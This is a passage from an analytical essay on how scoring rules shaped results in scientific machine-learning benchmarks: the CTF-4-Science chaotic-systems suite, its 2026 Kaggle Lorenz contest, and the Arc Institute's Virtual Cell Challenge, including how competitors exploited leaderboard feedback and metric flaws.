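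The long forecasts also look erratic when the noise level changes. Six of the thirteen methods score higher on the long forecast from high noise (E6) than on the one from medium noise (E4), even though more noise should make the task harder. The LSTM rises from 50.75 on E4 to 72.13 on E6, and SINDy rises from −96.80 to −18.27. ODE-LSTM has the best E4 score of all, 69.92, but falls to −82.40 on E6. This may be partly because the organisers tuned a separate model for each task, so a method's two scores can come from quite different settings.

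### Kuramoto-Sivashinsky: a file of zeros in sixth place

The averages on the second system are all low. ODE-LSTM has the highest at 18.57, followed by the reservoir at 18.32. Predicting zero everywhere scores 0.00, which is higher than seven of the twelve methods.

SINDy is one of those seven, with an average of −3.54. It scores 84.38 on the short forecast from clean data and ranks second to the reservoir on both interpolation and extrapolation, although its scores there are just 10.01 and 10.51. Its scores of −92.67 and −100 on two long forecasts from noisy data pull its average below zero. If zeros had been submitted for those two forecasts, its average would be 12.5 and it would rank third.

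FNO scores 99.00 on the short forecast from clean data and has the best scores of any method on the long forecasts from noisy data (74.46 and 54.34), but it scores −100 on the long forecast from clean data. Its average of −1.28 is close to PyKoopman's −1.58, even though PyKoopman never scores above 39.

In one sense, it is reasonable for a blank file to outrank such methods. A negative score means that the forecast was further from the truth than no forecast, and an engineer who acted on it would have been better off without it. But she would only be misled if she used the method in the regime where it fails. That failure still lowers the average that everyone sees, including people with clean data, to whom it is irrelevant.

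One failed forecast greatly lowered the reservoir's average. The reservoir scores −100 on both E9 and E10, which the referee computes from the same forecast, made from 100 noisy steps. Replacing that forecast with zeros would have raised the average from 18.32 to 35.0, nearly double ODE-LSTM's.

The published score for E10 is −100, with a spread of 100. If the organisers had clipped each run first, a mean of −100 would require all five runs to score exactly −100, and the spread would be zero. They must have averaged the five runs and clipped afterwards. A single run that diverges to huge values is therefore enough to give a method the minimum score, even if the other four runs were good.

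Which method has the highest average also depends on the version of the table, although both versions nominally report the same experiment. In another version that the organisers have circulated, the long-forecast scores differ, but the short-forecast and cleaning scores are the same for every method except FNO. The reservoir has the highest average in that version, at 18.88, followed by the LSTM at 15.61 and ODE-LSTM at 11.85. SINDy, at −3.00, is still below the file of zeros.

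With 100 steps of training data, no method could make an accurate short forecast of the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky system. The best score was 7.28 with clean data and 6.37 with noisy data. The averages don't show this failure because even the leading methods combine these near-zero scores with scores in the 80s and 90s on the first task and with large negative scores.

### The organisers' explanation

Wyder and colleagues attribute each method's uneven scores to its built-in assumptions. SINDy should do well when its library contains the true terms of the equation. DeepONet, FNO and PINNs come from work on smooth functions and interpolation, so repeatedly feeding their own predictions back in goes beyond their intended use. LSTMs and related models need plenty of data. They describe reservoir computers as "very well adapted for chaotic time series".

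This explanation fits the reservoir's results on clean data well. The reservoir scores above 99.9 on the clean short forecast of both systems and has the best interpolation and extrapolation scores on both. The explanation accounts less well for its very poor scores on long forecasts from noisy data.

SINDy's low scores are harder to explain. The right-hand sides of the Lorenz equations contain only the terms $x$, $y$, $z$, $xy$ and $xz$, and recovering them from data is a standard demonstration of the method. With 10,000 clean steps, SINDy should be close to perfect, but it scores 81.83 on E1, well behind the LSTM, which has no equation built in. The time step is a likely cause. SINDy has to estimate rates of change from the data, and about 15 steps per loop of the attractor is coarse for that. Noise makes these estimates much worse, which would explain why its cleaned-up data at high noise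 score −29.22 when the average scores 56.50. If so, the low scores reflect sampling and settings more than whether the library held the right terms.

DeepONet's results on both systems go against the explanation. It comes second on the Lorenz system, which the organisers mention as a surprise, because it was not designed to predict three numbers that change over time. It comes ninth on the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky system, even though that system has a spatial pattern for it to work on.

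The claim about LSTMs and scarce data is true, but it applies to the other methods too. On Lorenz, no method beats the average by a full point when it has only 100 steps from which to learn a short forecast. All these explanations came after the results, and no experiment in the paper varies one assumption while holding the rest of a method fixed. They are reasonable guesses about where to look next.

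### Earthquake waves

Yermakov and colleagues used the same twelve scores to test eighteen methods on two seismic data sets: simulated earthquake waves at 2,048 sensors around the globe, and real recordings from an undersea fibre-optic cable that registers strain at 3,000 points. They shifted the global data to have an average of zero, so predicting zero and predicting the average score almost the same, close to 0 on every task. This largely removes the mismatch of scales between short and long forecasts seen on Lorenz.

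On the global data, the LSTM's high scores offset its low ones in the average. It comes first with 13.18, and the only other method clearly above zero is ODE-LSTM with 5.71. The LSTM's twelve scores add up to 158 points. Cleaning contributes 119 and the five long forecasts contribute 100. The five short forecasts, which test how well a method predicts what the waves will do next, contribute −61. On four of those five, the LSTM does worse than a blank file. Its worst score is −40.07 on E7, where it has 500 clean steps to learn from, compared with 100 for Lorenz.

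FNO cleans the global data best, scoring 80.82 at low noise and 75.81 at high noise, but its average over all twelve scores is −30.92. Someone who only wanted to remove noise from seismograms would find it ranked below the file of zeros. Six pretrained forecasting models have −100 on all twelve scores, which is the score given to a method that produces no result.

On the cable recordings, PyKoopman leads with 12.70, followed by ODE-LSTM with 11.58. Yermakov and colleagues report −8.00 for the LSTM on these recordings, which contradicts the paper's statement that the LSTM and ODE-LSTM take the top two places on both data sets. Sundial, a pretrained forecasting model, makes the best short forecasts from the cable data in three regimes, scoring 49.57 with the full clean record, 33.24 with limited clean data and 13.83 with limited noisy data, but its average is −0.57, just below that of the blank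 file.

Yermakov and colleagues draw the same lesson from the LSTM's failure on limited data and advise practitioners to choose a method by the scores that match their purpose. They also conclude that machine learning is still far from useful on such data. The individual scores support that conclusion for forecasting, but it seems too harsh for cleaning, where several methods score above 80 on the cable data. However, the cleaning scores also lack a comparison with the untouched noisy file.

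### A molten salt reactor

*CTF4Nuclear* (Price, Riva and colleagues, 2026) applied the twelve scores to a simulated nuclear reactor whose fuel circulates as a hot liquid. The methods forecast power, temperature and flow speed at thousands of points. The organisers added a third baseline, which always predicts the last observed value. This baseline does well because the reactor's state changes slowly. Its average score is 62.67, compared with −0.51 for always predicting the mean. Only PyKoopman, which ranked tenth of thirteen on Lorenz, scores higher, with 70.97.

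| Score | PyKoopman | Reservoir | Moirai-2 | Repeat last value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1: short forecast, clean data | 87.46 | 92.36 | 84.85 | 81.20 |
| E2: long forecast, clean data | 31.12 | 87.44 | 72.54 | 71.79 |
| E3: cleaning, lower noise | 90.91 | 98.85 | −100 | 25.45 |
| E5: cleaning, higher noise | 86.92 | 98.85 | −100 | −25.46 |
| E9: short forecast, limited noisy data | 92.59 | −100 | 88.77 | 85.88 |
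| E10: long forecast, limited noisy data | 65.95 | −100 | 51.52 | 49.53 |
| E11: interpolation | 43.36 | 86.08 | 94.79 | 94.03 |
| E12: extrapolation | 42.56 | 83.75 | 93.29 | 90.65 |
| **Mean of all twelve** | **70.97** | **57.22** | **47.24** | **62.67** |

On interpolation and extrapolation, the leading method scores about 50 points lower than a baseline that repeats the last value. Its score of 42.56 on E12 means an error of 57%, compared with 9% for the baseline. Price and colleagues call PyKoopman "more reliable overall", which is true for noisy or scarce data but not for a reactor run under new conditions.

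The reservoir beats PyKoopman on eight of the twelve scores but ranks below it because it has no result on two tasks. It scores 92.09 and 92.78 on limited clean data and fails only on the limited noisy data, though Price and colleagues describe this as a complete failure on limited data. As with the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky data, both missing scores depend on one forecast. Submitting a file of zeros in place of that forecast would have raised the reservoir's average to 73.9 and put it in first place.

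PyKoopman has a higher overall average than the baseline only because it is better at removing noise. The baseline repeats the last value, which works very badly for cleaning, and PyKoopman scores a total of 178 points more on the two cleaning tasks, E3 and E5. On the ten forecasting scores, the baseline averages 75.2 and PyKoopman 67.4. Moirai-2, a pretrained forecasting model, has the highest forecasting average at 76.7, only 1.5 points above the baseline. It ranks seventh overall because it returned no cleaned data and scored −100 on both cleaning tasks.

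## The 2026 Lorenz contest: raising the average one task at a time

In March 2026 the Chaotic Systems Challenge opened on Kaggle, letting outsiders compete on the Lorenz data until 25 May. It was part of AI-DEEDS 2026, a workshop on machine learning and energy efficiency, which offered $1,000 in prizes and a workshop talk for the winner. The workshop's page, AI-DEEDS's *ACM e-Energy 2026 Workshop*, lists four of the suite's creators among the organisers.

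Entrants submitted the usual nine predictions, totaling 27,000 rows, but the leaderboard showed them only the mean of the twelve scores. To find out how a method did on one task, they had to change only that task's file and see how much the mean moved. A twelve-point change in a single score moved the mean by one point.

Neither of the organisers' pages gives final standings, but four entries have both a paper and a public score: Lu's, Li's (*Divide-and-Conquer Modeling for the CTF-4-Science Lorenz Benchmark*, 2026), Zaregarizi and Yavari's (*Adaptive Reservoir Computing for Multi-Scenario Chaotic System Forecasting*, 2026), and Gokhman's (*LSTM Variants for Chaotic Dynamical Systems*, 2026).

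| Entry | Approach | Public score |
|---|---|---|
| Lu | A separate predictor for each stretch of rows that counts | 83.86 |
| Li | A separate method for each group of tasks | 79.63 |
| Zaregarizi and Yavari | Reservoir computers throughout, trained and run differently in each regime | 74.91 |
| Gokhman | One neural network design with the same settings for all nine files | 58.81 (best of seven designs) |

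The best of the organisers' own methods in 2025, the LSTM, averaged 64.54.

### Nine files, several methods

Li started with neural networks that read a stretch of the series, predict the next state and then continue from their own predictions. The best scored 56.55. The networks' forecasts often looked reasonable over a short test window but then drifted away from the true values. Li then fitted the constants of the Lorenz equations to the data and ran the equations forward, which scored 67.33.

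The third attempt, next-generation reservoir computing, scored 75.32. It multiplies together values from the current state and a few earlier ones in various combinations, then fits a linear rule that predicts the next state from these products. Despite its name, it contains no random network. The method suits the Lorenz system well because the system's equations contain nothing more complicated than a product of two variables.

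Li then stopped looking for a better overall model and replaced the files group by group. The last column shows each change in the average multiplied by twelve, assuming that only the named scores changed.

| Change | Average afterwards | Points gained on the scores concerned |
|---|---|---|
| A smoothing filter for the two cleaning tasks (E3, E5) | 78.42 | 37 |
| Small adjustments | 78.51 | 1 |
| Retrained long forecasts from noisy data (E4, E6) | 79.52 | 12 |
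| Fitted equations for the first 20 clean steps (E1) | 79.58 | 0.7 |
| The same correction, exaggerated | 79.62 | 0.5 |
| A blend of two forecasts for interpolation (E11) | 79.63 | 0.1 |

Almost three quarters of the gain after 75.32 came from cleaning the series with a Savitzky-Golay filter, which does no forecasting. The filter slides a five-row window along the series, fits a simple curve to the rows in each window and keeps the curve's middle value.

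For the noisy forecasts, Li also submitted each replacement separately. The new E4 file alone raised the average from 78.51 to 78.89, and the new E6 file alone raised it to 79.14. These gains of 0.38 and 0.63 correspond to 4.6 and 7.6 points on the two scores. They add up to 1.01, exactly the gain from submitting both files together. The totals had to match, because the average is a mean and neither file affects the other's score, but Li took the match as a sign that the improvement was reliable. Li's use of several held-out stretches of the training data to choose the new models is better evidence. Even so, 4.6 points is a small gain on a long forecast, where the scores of the organisers' own methods often varied by tens of points between training runs.

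### A better fit that lowered the average

For the clean forecast, Li fitted the three constants to neighbouring rows of the training file and got 10.02, 28.69 and 2.66. The typical error of a single step fell from 0.16 with the nominal constants to 0.01. Nearly all of the improvement comes from raising $r$ from 28 to 28.69, which moves the next value of $y$ by about 0.27, enough to produce a root-mean-square error of 0.16 over the three variables. So the data seem to come from a slightly higher $r$ than the 28 that Wyder and colleagues state.

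Li then used the fitted equations for the whole forecast of 1,000 steps, and the average fell to 77.42. The paper doesn't give the score just before this change. The two scores for this file fell by a total of 25 points if it was 79.52, or 13 if it was 78.51. The loss must have been on E2, which compares histograms of the last 500 rows, because the same equations improved E1 when Li used them for only the first 20 steps.

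Li's better equations produced a worse histogram. Zaregarizi and Yavari had the same problem and attributed it to the small remaining error in $r$, which shifts the whole distribution of values. That shift looks far too small to explain Li's result. A one-step error of 0.01 allows an error of about 0.04 in $r$, which would shift $z$ by about 0.04 on average, and each histogram bin is more than 1 wide.

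Luck is a more likely explanation. By row 501 even a very good forecast has long separated from the true path, and 500 rows is a small sample to spread over 41 bins. If the rows were independent draws, two samples from the same system would differ enough to score only about 70. Successive Lorenz values aren't independent, so that figure is rough, but it means one path from the right equations can easily score ten points more or less than another.

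The forecast that Li replaced had already held up in earlier leaderboard comparisons, and its last 500 rows may have been a lucky match. An earlier experiment also suggests this. Li raised an average from 67.33 to 68.37 by changing which part of a trajectory supplied the ending, a gain of about 12 points on a single score if only one score changed. Li could have tested for luck by running the fitted equations from several slightly different starting points, but the paper reports no such test.

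Instead, Li kept the fitted equations for rows 1 to 20 and the old forecast for everything after. The submitted path therefore switches from one trajectory to another at row 21, which no Lorenz system does. The scores don't cover rows 21 to 500.

Lu took this much further. For three of the five long forecasts, Lu simulated a large collection of Lorenz data, took 500 evenly spaced quantiles of each variable (the values that divide its distribution into equal shares), and shuffled each variable's quantiles separately to make the final rows. These rows combine values of $x$, $y$ and $z$ that never occur together. The shuffling has no effect on the score, and Lu added it so that the values wouldn't form an obvious ramp. The first submission with such endings scored 83.62, up from 82.81 at the previous stage Lu lists. That increase in the average is equivalent to a total gain of about ten points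 across three scores.

This works because a smooth set of quantiles has no sampling noise of its own, so only the noise in the true data lowers its score. By the rough calculation above, a scrambled file of these quantiles should score nearly 80 on this metric, while a simulation of the correct equations should score about 70. For the long forecasts from noisy data, Zaregarizi and Yavari still submitted a path that their model had produced. They generated 20 forecasts from slightly different starting points and chose the one whose histogram best matched the training data.

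### Choosing weights from the leaderboard

After 79.58, Li exaggerated the correction to the first 20 steps. If $A$ is the old forecast and $B$ the one from the fitted equations, the blend is

$$\hat{X}(w) = A + w\,(B - A)$$

A weight of 0 keeps the old forecast, and a weight of 1 replaces it with the value from the equations. Li tried 1.15, 1.25 and higher weights, and the average kept rising. It was 79.62 at both 1.95 and 2.05, and Li kept 1.95. Where the old forecast was 10.0 and the equations gave 10.4, the submission therefore contained 10.78.

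There is no physical reason to do this. It helps if the fitted forecast is still slightly wrong in the same direction as the old one, as it evidently was for these 20 rows. From another starting point, the best weight might be 1 or less.

The leaderboard reveals such a weight very efficiently. The squared relative error is

$$S(w)^2 = \frac{\lVert X - A - w\,(B - A)\rVert^2}{\lVert X\rVert^2}$$

and since $X$, $A$ and $B$ don't change, this is a parabola in $w$. Three exact scores determine it and its lowest point, and that point depends on the hidden answers $X$. The public scores are nearly exact, too. Lu quotes them to five decimals, which makes a change of about 0.0001 in a single score visible. E1 depends on only 60 hidden numbers, so a competitor who altered one number at a time could work out all of them in roughly 60 submissions. There is no sign that anyone did this, but a hidden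 test set gives limited protection when it is this small and the feedback this precise.

Blum and Hardt analysed the general problem in *The Ladder* (2015). In a simulated contest with 12,000 yes-or-no answers, 4,000 of which decided the public score, they submitted random guesses, kept those that scored above 50%, and combined them by majority vote. The combined guesses scored much better than chance on the public leaderboard but no better than chance on the other 8,000 answers. The bias that such an attack adds to the public score grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt{k/n}$, where $k$ is the number of submissions and $n$ the number of answers behind the public score.

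Their remedy is to publish a new score only if it beats the competitor's previous best by a clear margin. With a margin of 0.2 points, Li would have seen no change in the published score after 79.52 and would have had no basis for choosing a weight of 1.95 over 1.15.

Repeated submissions don't always lead to overfitting. Blum and Hardt also examined a real Kaggle contest on photo quality, with 1,785 valid submissions from 200 teams, and found little overfitting. But that contest's public score was based on 3,600 photos, far more than 60 numbers from one trajectory. Kaggle also usually guards against overfitting by computing the final ranking from a separate part of the test data. None of the four Lorenz papers reports a score on separate test data, so it is unknown how much of each total would remain on such data.

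In Li's case the tuned weights matter little to the total, since everything after 79.58 added 0.05. The larger worry is that both Li and Lu used public scores to choose their methods. Lu did so because local tests had been misleading. One of them predicted a gain of about 8 points on the short forecast from 100 clean steps, but the average rose by 0.08, which is about one point on that score. Lu concluded that changes on the leaderboard should be "treated as supervision", that is, learned from directly. But local tests are misleading here because results on one short stretch of the attractor are a poor guide to results on another, and the leaderboard's stretch is just as short. Public scores are therefore a better guide to performance on the leaderboard, but not obviously to performance on anything else.

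### What the assembled entry can be used for

The comparison between entrants is weak evidence that different regimes need different methods, which the suite was built to reveal, even though the four totals rise with the degree of specialisation. Gokhman treated the two cleaning tasks as forecasts of 10,000 steps. A forecast that has drifted from the truth scores about 37 on such a task, while a good cleaning method scores more than 95, so this choice alone probably lowered Gokhman's average by around ten points. Gokhman's networks also had no access to the Lorenz equations, which Li and Lu both used.

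Li's sequence of submissions is better evidence, since the person and the data stay the same. The best overall method gained 37 points from a simple filter on the cleaning tasks. The fitted equations improved the start of the clean forecast but worsened its end, though the latter may have been bad luck. Gokhman's plain LSTM is a smaller example. Its one-step error on the clean file was also about 0.01, and its total was 56.81.

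Wyder and colleagues expected their twelve scores to prevent "a winner takes all framework", because each method would excel at something different. However, the contest rewarded the highest mean, and the suite scores a method rather than one trained model, so it made sense to combine several methods and enter them as one. The 79.63 is therefore the score of a collection of forecasters and a list that assigns each file to one of them.

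Scoring this is fair to some extent, because a scientist usually knows whether her measurements are noisy or scarce and can choose a method accordingly. But she doesn't know in advance that only the first 20 and the last 500 rows of her forecast will matter, and she can't splice in a better ending when she needs the whole path. She may not have the equations. The Lorenz system is a useful test because it stands in for systems whose equations nobody has written down, and neither Li's correction nor Lu's simulated endings would be available for those. Wyder and colleagues plan to have each submission declare what prior knowledge it uses, which would at least separate these entries from ones that learn from the data alone.

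For the same reason, the 15-point gap between Li's total and the 2025 LSTM's is a poor measure of progress in forecasting. Some individual steps are more useful than the totals. When Lu replaced a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, with a Savitzky-Golay filter from 1964, the two cleaning scores rose by a combined 26 points, which raised the average from 78.83 to 80.99. Anyone with a noisy sensor can try the same filter.

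## The Virtual Cell Challenge: how one of three metrics stopped counting

In the Lorenz contest a single score could fall to −100, so competitors who gave up on a task lowered their average. The Virtual Cell Challenge, a cell biology contest that the nonprofit Arc Institute first held in 2025, gave three metrics equal weight but counted any result worse than the baseline as zero. On one of the metrics, almost nobody could beat the baseline, and falling far below it did not reduce a competitor's overall score.

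A virtual cell is a model that predicts how a living cell will react to an intervention. In this challenge, the intervention is a knockdown, in which researchers use CRISPR interference to turn down one gene. They then count RNA molecules in each cell to see how active its roughly 18,000 genes are. Arc's staff did this for 300 genes in human embryonic stem cells, with about 1,000 cells per knockdown. *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025*, by yuntaozhang999, reproduces the organisers' commentary from *Cell*, which explains how they split the data. Competitors received the measurements for 150 knockdowns and had to predict the rest, 50 for a live leaderboard and 100 for the final ranking. They could also use published experiments in which other labs had silenced the same genes in other kinds of cell.

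More than 1,200 teams submitted results, according to Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*, and the winner received $100,000.

### An error, a list of genes and a rank

The mean absolute error is the simplest of the three metrics. For each knockdown, the organisers average the predicted cells into one profile and take its mean absolute difference from the measured profile over all genes.

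Biologists mostly want to know which genes respond to a knockdown. The differential expression score therefore compares two lists of responding genes, one computed from the predicted cells and one from the real cells. *PRiMeFlow* (2026), a paper from the biotech company Altos Labs, gives the formula as

$$\text{DES} = \frac{\lvert G_{\text{pred}} \cap G_{\text{true}} \rvert}{\lvert G_{\text{true}} \rvert}$$

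If 100 genes really respond and the model predicts 80 responding genes, of which 30 are right, the score is 0.30. If the model predicts more than 100, only the 100 with the largest predicted changes count.

The perturbation discrimination score tests whether a model can tell knockdowns apart. The referee takes the predicted effect of one knockdown, meaning the change from untreated cells, and measures its distance from the true effect of every knockdown in the test. The distance is the sum of the absolute differences over all genes. If the correct knockdown is the $r$-th closest of $N$, the score is

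$$\text{PDS} = 1 - \frac{r - 1}{N}$$

so coming 11th out of 100 earns 0.90. A model that predicts the same effect every time gets each rank once and averages about one half, no better than guessing.

The *Cell* commentary gives a good reason for combining the three metrics. A model that always names the genes that usually respond can get a decent differential expression score, but its discrimination score will be at chance. Another model might separate the knockdowns by some subtle signal and still produce a useless list of genes. The error was meant to cover everything else, including the genes that don't respond. The organisers also announced that they would "enforce minimum thresholds on all metrics", so that nobody could do well on one at the expense of the others, but the scoring rule they eventually used did nearly the opposite.

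### 5.3 points with the floor, −155 without it

For every knockdown, the baseline predicts the average effect of the training knockdowns. The organisers rescale each metric as in the river example, so that the baseline gets 0 and a perfect result gets 1. They then set negative scores to 0 and average the three scores, and the leaderboard shows this average multiplied by 100. *The Real Value of the Virtual Cell Challenge*, by the competitor nathanlapierre731428, describes the rule this way. Arc Institute's scoring software, *cell-eval*, includes the comparison with a baseline, and the official wrap-up confirms that results worse than the mean baseline carried no penalty.

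The rule also reproduces totals that competitors published. *Virtual Cell Challenge Shenanigans*, by claudiachu99, reports an entry with raw values of 0.239, 0.519 and 0.157 and a total of 5.3. The baseline's values come from *A little foray into the virtual cell challenge*, by lcmchris.

| Metric | Entry | Baseline | Rescaled, × 100 | With the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differential expression | 0.239 | 0.106 | 14.9 | 14.9 |
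| Discrimination | 0.519 | 0.514 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.157 | 0.027 | −481.5 | 0 |
| **Mean** | | | **−155.2** | **5.3** |

The entry's error is almost six times the baseline's. With the floor, the total would have been 5.3 whether the error was 0.03 or 30.

### Why nobody worked on the error

Most genes barely respond to most knockdowns, and the measurements are noisy, so a baseline that predicts the average response usually has a small error. A model that predicts large, specific effects gets some of them wrong and ends up with a larger error. Arc Institute reports that almost all models did worse than the baseline on this metric.

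Under this scoring rule, a team that got its error 10% below the baseline's, which hardly any could, would earn 3.3 points. Raising the discrimination score by 0.05 earned 3.4 points, and a team lost no points if its error doubled in the process. The winning entry's error was more than 37 times the baseline's, and nathanlapierre731428 notes that this was the lowest error in the top ten. Without the floor, the winner's total would have been about −1,130 even with perfect results on the other two metrics.

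gmdbioinformatics (2025), in *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2*, describes the error as the natural counterweight to the other metrics. Distorting the data to make effects look bigger could raise the other two scores, but it should also have ruined the error, and the floor removed that cost.

The organisers had a reason for the floor. In a message that lcmchris quotes, they say they chose not to penalise a model for one bad metric because it might still be better than others on the rest. That is a fair concern. The Kuramoto-Sivashinsky results showed how one very bad forecast can push a useful method below a file of zeros, and the same would have happened here on a larger scale. By nathanlapierre731428's account, all of the top 50 entries would have had negative totals without the floor, so anyone who submitted the baseline itself would have beaten them. Since the baseline's error is so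 small, each additional multiple of it costs 33 points, and the error would have become almost the only metric that mattered. (Competitors would of course have built different entries under that rule, so the recalculated totals don't tell us who would have won.)

A limit below zero would have been less drastic than either a limit at zero or no limit. With Wyder and colleagues' limit of −100, the entry in the table would have had a total of −28. Letting the error score fall to that limit would have lowered the total by 33.3 points, as much as a perfect discrimination score adds, so exaggeration would have been a poor strategy.

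### How exaggerating a prediction improves its rank

The discrimination score depends on which true effect is closest to the prediction, not on how close it is. Overestimating an effect therefore doesn't lower the score, but underestimating it can. nathanlapierre731428 gives an example with one gene, whose activity rises by 1 under the correct knockdown and by 0.1 under another. A prediction of 1 is closer to the correct effect by 0.9, and so is a prediction of 10, which is ten times too large. A prediction of 0.55 is equally far from both effects.

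With several genes, exaggerating a prediction can even turn a wrong match into a right one. Suppose knockdown P changes three genes by (4, −2, 0) and knockdown Q changes them by (0, 1, 0). A model's prediction for P has all three genes rising by the same amount, so the direction is right for the first gene and wrong for the second.

| Predicted effect | Distance from P | Distance from Q | Closer to |
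|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 7 | 2 | Q |
| (2, 2, 2) | 8 | 5 | Q |
| (10, 10, 10) | 28 | 29 | P |
| (100, 100, 100) | 298 | 299 | P |

The prediction in the second row has the same total size as P's true effect, but it is still closer to Q's, because Q's true effect is small and a small effect is close to most predictions. Multiplying the original prediction by ten makes P the closer match but also makes the error four times as large.

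From a certain size on, the gap between the two distances stays at 1. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Distance Metrics and Scaling on the Perturbation Discrimination Score*, derive why. If $p_j$ is the predicted change in gene $j$, $t_j$ the true one and $c$ a large multiplier, the distance becomes

$$\sum_j \lvert c\,p_j - t_j \rvert = c \sum_j \lvert p_j \rvert - \sum_j \operatorname{sign}(p_j)\,t_j$$

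The first sum is the same whichever knockdown the prediction is compared with, so only the second affects the rank. The second sum adds up the sizes of the true changes, counting each as positive if the model got the direction right and negative if it didn't. For P that is 4 − 2 + 0 = 2, and for Q it is 1. If a prediction is exaggerated enough, its rank therefore depends only on the directions it predicts, and genes with larger true changes count more.

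Liu and colleagues tested the discrimination score on real data by using the measured effects of 115 knockdowns in a leukaemia cell line, unchanged, as predictions for the same knockdowns in Arc's stem cells. The predictions scored barely above 0.5. When they replaced the distance with cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two effects and ignores their size, the same predictions scored nearly 0.8. With the original distance, rescaling each prediction to the correct total size didn't improve the score, but multiplying all of them by a growing constant raised it sharply until it levelled off.

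Liu and colleagues say that exaggerating predictions to raise the score isn't "hacking", because any distance that mixes size with direction behaves this way. They had a stake in the question because, as Team Outlier, they came third in the Challenge with a model that multiplied its predictions by a factor chosen on the training data. Their argument is partly right, since the leukaemia data did contain real information about the stem cells, which the original distance hid and exaggeration recovered. But they also write in the same paper that a larger scale "can artificially inflate the score", and a biologist who wants to know how active a gene will be can't use a prediction that a team has multiplied to rank higher.

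### Why discrimination counted about twice as much

The two remaining metrics had equal weights, but the same increase in raw value earned 1.84 times as many points on discrimination as on differential expression. The baseline scored 0.514 on discrimination, 0.486 short of a perfect score, while on differential expression it was 0.894 short. Closing either gap earned 33.3 points, so an increase of 0.01 added 0.69 points on discrimination and 0.37 on differential expression. Arc Institute reports that the runner-up, XLearning Lab, noticed this difference and designed its entry around it.

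This mattered because getting from the baseline to a perfect result was harder on differential expression than on the other metric. nathanlapierre731428 split the real cells for each knockdown into two halves and scored one half as a prediction of the other. Even this scored only about 0.39 on differential expression, because many of the genes on the "true" lists were there by chance. The statistical test behind the lists ranks cells by a gene's activity, and for a gene that is almost silent, one or two stray RNA molecules can change the ranks a great deal. A raw score of 0.39 is worth 10.6 points. A full-sized repeat of the experiment might score somewhat higher than half of the cells did, but most of the 33.3 points for differential expression were probably out of reach for any honest entry.

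Small changes in how the organisers computed discrimination therefore changed the totals a lot. Early versions of the scoring code had a bug that made the metric ignore whether a gene's activity rose or fell. When the organisers fixed it in October, one of claudiachu99's entries dropped from 9.4 to 5.8 points, although the entry itself was the same.

### How much biology a good entry needed

Arc Institute argues that understanding the metrics was not enough, and that teams "still needed to capture real biological signals" to do well on differential expression and reach the top. The mathematics of the discrimination score partly supports this. Exaggerating the predicted changes can raise the score if the model already has their directions right, but a model whose directions are unrelated to the knockdown stays near 0.5 at any scale.

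The claim is weaker for differential expression, the metric Arc names. The entry in the worked example scored 0.239, more than twice the baseline, without a model of what any gene does. Claudiachu99 had noticed that the same genes kept responding, some in about 100 of the 150 training knockdowns, and that these were mostly genes that are very active in untreated cells. The organisers had also published the number of cells and the typical RNA count for each test knockdown, which roughly predict how many genes respond. The entry used these figures to estimate the number of responding genes, then filled the list with the most active ones in untreated cells.

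Other teams got a similar list, accidentally or deliberately. They submitted their untreated control cells as raw counts and their predicted cells as logarithms of counts, which made every gene appear to have changed. The metric then kept the genes with the largest apparent changes, which were the most active ones. According to gmdbioinformatics, random data put through such transformations sometimes outscored the top models.

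The organisers updated their software to reject mismatched files, but claudiachu99 found another trick. Competitors supplied their own control cells, so they could set those cells' values close to zero and submit the real average of untreated cells as the prediction for every knockdown. On the training data, this entry scored 0.32 on differential expression, not far below the 0.39 from half of the actual experiment. Its error was 0.026, slightly better than the baseline's. Removing the floor would not have stopped this trick, because the floor wasn't raising any of the entry's scores. It would have been better for the organisers to supply the control cells themselves.

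The trick did not improve discrimination, which stayed at 0.52, so a team still needed some knowledge of individual knockdowns to get a high total. The winning team, from BioMap Research, trained a neural network on published knockdown data. After finding that AI alone did not reliably beat simple statistics on differential expression or error, they also gave the network each gene's average activity and how often that gene had responded in training.

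### The Generalist Prize

By the time the problem was obvious, hundreds of teams had built their entries around the existing rule. Arc thought it unfair to change the scoring mid-contest, so it added a second prize of $100,000, the Generalist Prize. The organisers took the 50 final entries with the highest totals and ranked them on each of seven metrics, the original three and four new ones, so an entry's rank on the error counted again. The entry with the best average rank won. That rule has its own weaknesses, which are discussed with HELM MMLU. The new metrics were two correlations between predicted and true changes in gene activity, a correlation for how strongly each knockdown affects the cell, and a measure of how well a model ranks responding genes above the rest.

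The winner was Altos Labs, which had not finished in the top three. Its model generates individual cells rather than one average profile per knockdown. The order also changed a good deal further down. nathanlapierre731428's own entry, a simple regression, moved from 38th to 10th, and a very similar method went from 15th to 3rd.

This is the best available evidence on what a wider set of metrics does, because only the scoring changed, while the entries and the data stayed the same. If anything, it understates the effect. The organisers chose the 50 candidates by the original total, so a model with cautious predictions, a small error and a middling discrimination score may have missed the shortlist. Also, only one of the seven metrics, the error, directly penalises exaggeration, and the four new ones mostly depend on order or pattern.

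The wider set of metrics also had a flaw. Turbine, which competed, reports in *How did we get a regression model to the top* that Arc's metric for the ranking of responding genes gave unexpectedly high scores to entries that predicted one average profile instead of varied cells. Altos Labs won without that advantage.

### The 2026 contest: six metrics and unfamiliar cells

For the second contest, the organisers changed the task and the scoring. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) describes six cell lines from different tissues, three for the live leaderboard and three for the final ranking. Competitors saw only untreated cells from each line and a list of genes to silence, and Arc released no training set. Arc says it changed the scoring because a narrow rule "invites optimization against the metric rather than the biology".

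Arc Institute's new scoring software, *cell_eval2*, lists the six metrics. One is a discrimination score that uses cosine similarity, as Liu and colleagues had suggested. In the three-gene example, this score places the prediction closer to Q at every size, so multiplying the prediction by ten doesn't improve the score. Two others measure the error in gene activity and the accuracy of the predicted changes, and both should get worse when a team exaggerates its predictions. The remaining three measure whether the changes go in the right direction, how far down the ranking of genes the directions stay right, and how well the predicted set of responding genes matches the true set.

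A score of 0 still means the average response, but 1 now means a repeat of the real measurement instead of perfection. This deals with the problem of the 0.39 ceiling, because no metric loses weight just for being noisy. The error metric has "capped" in its name, so beyond some point larger errors may still no longer lower the score.

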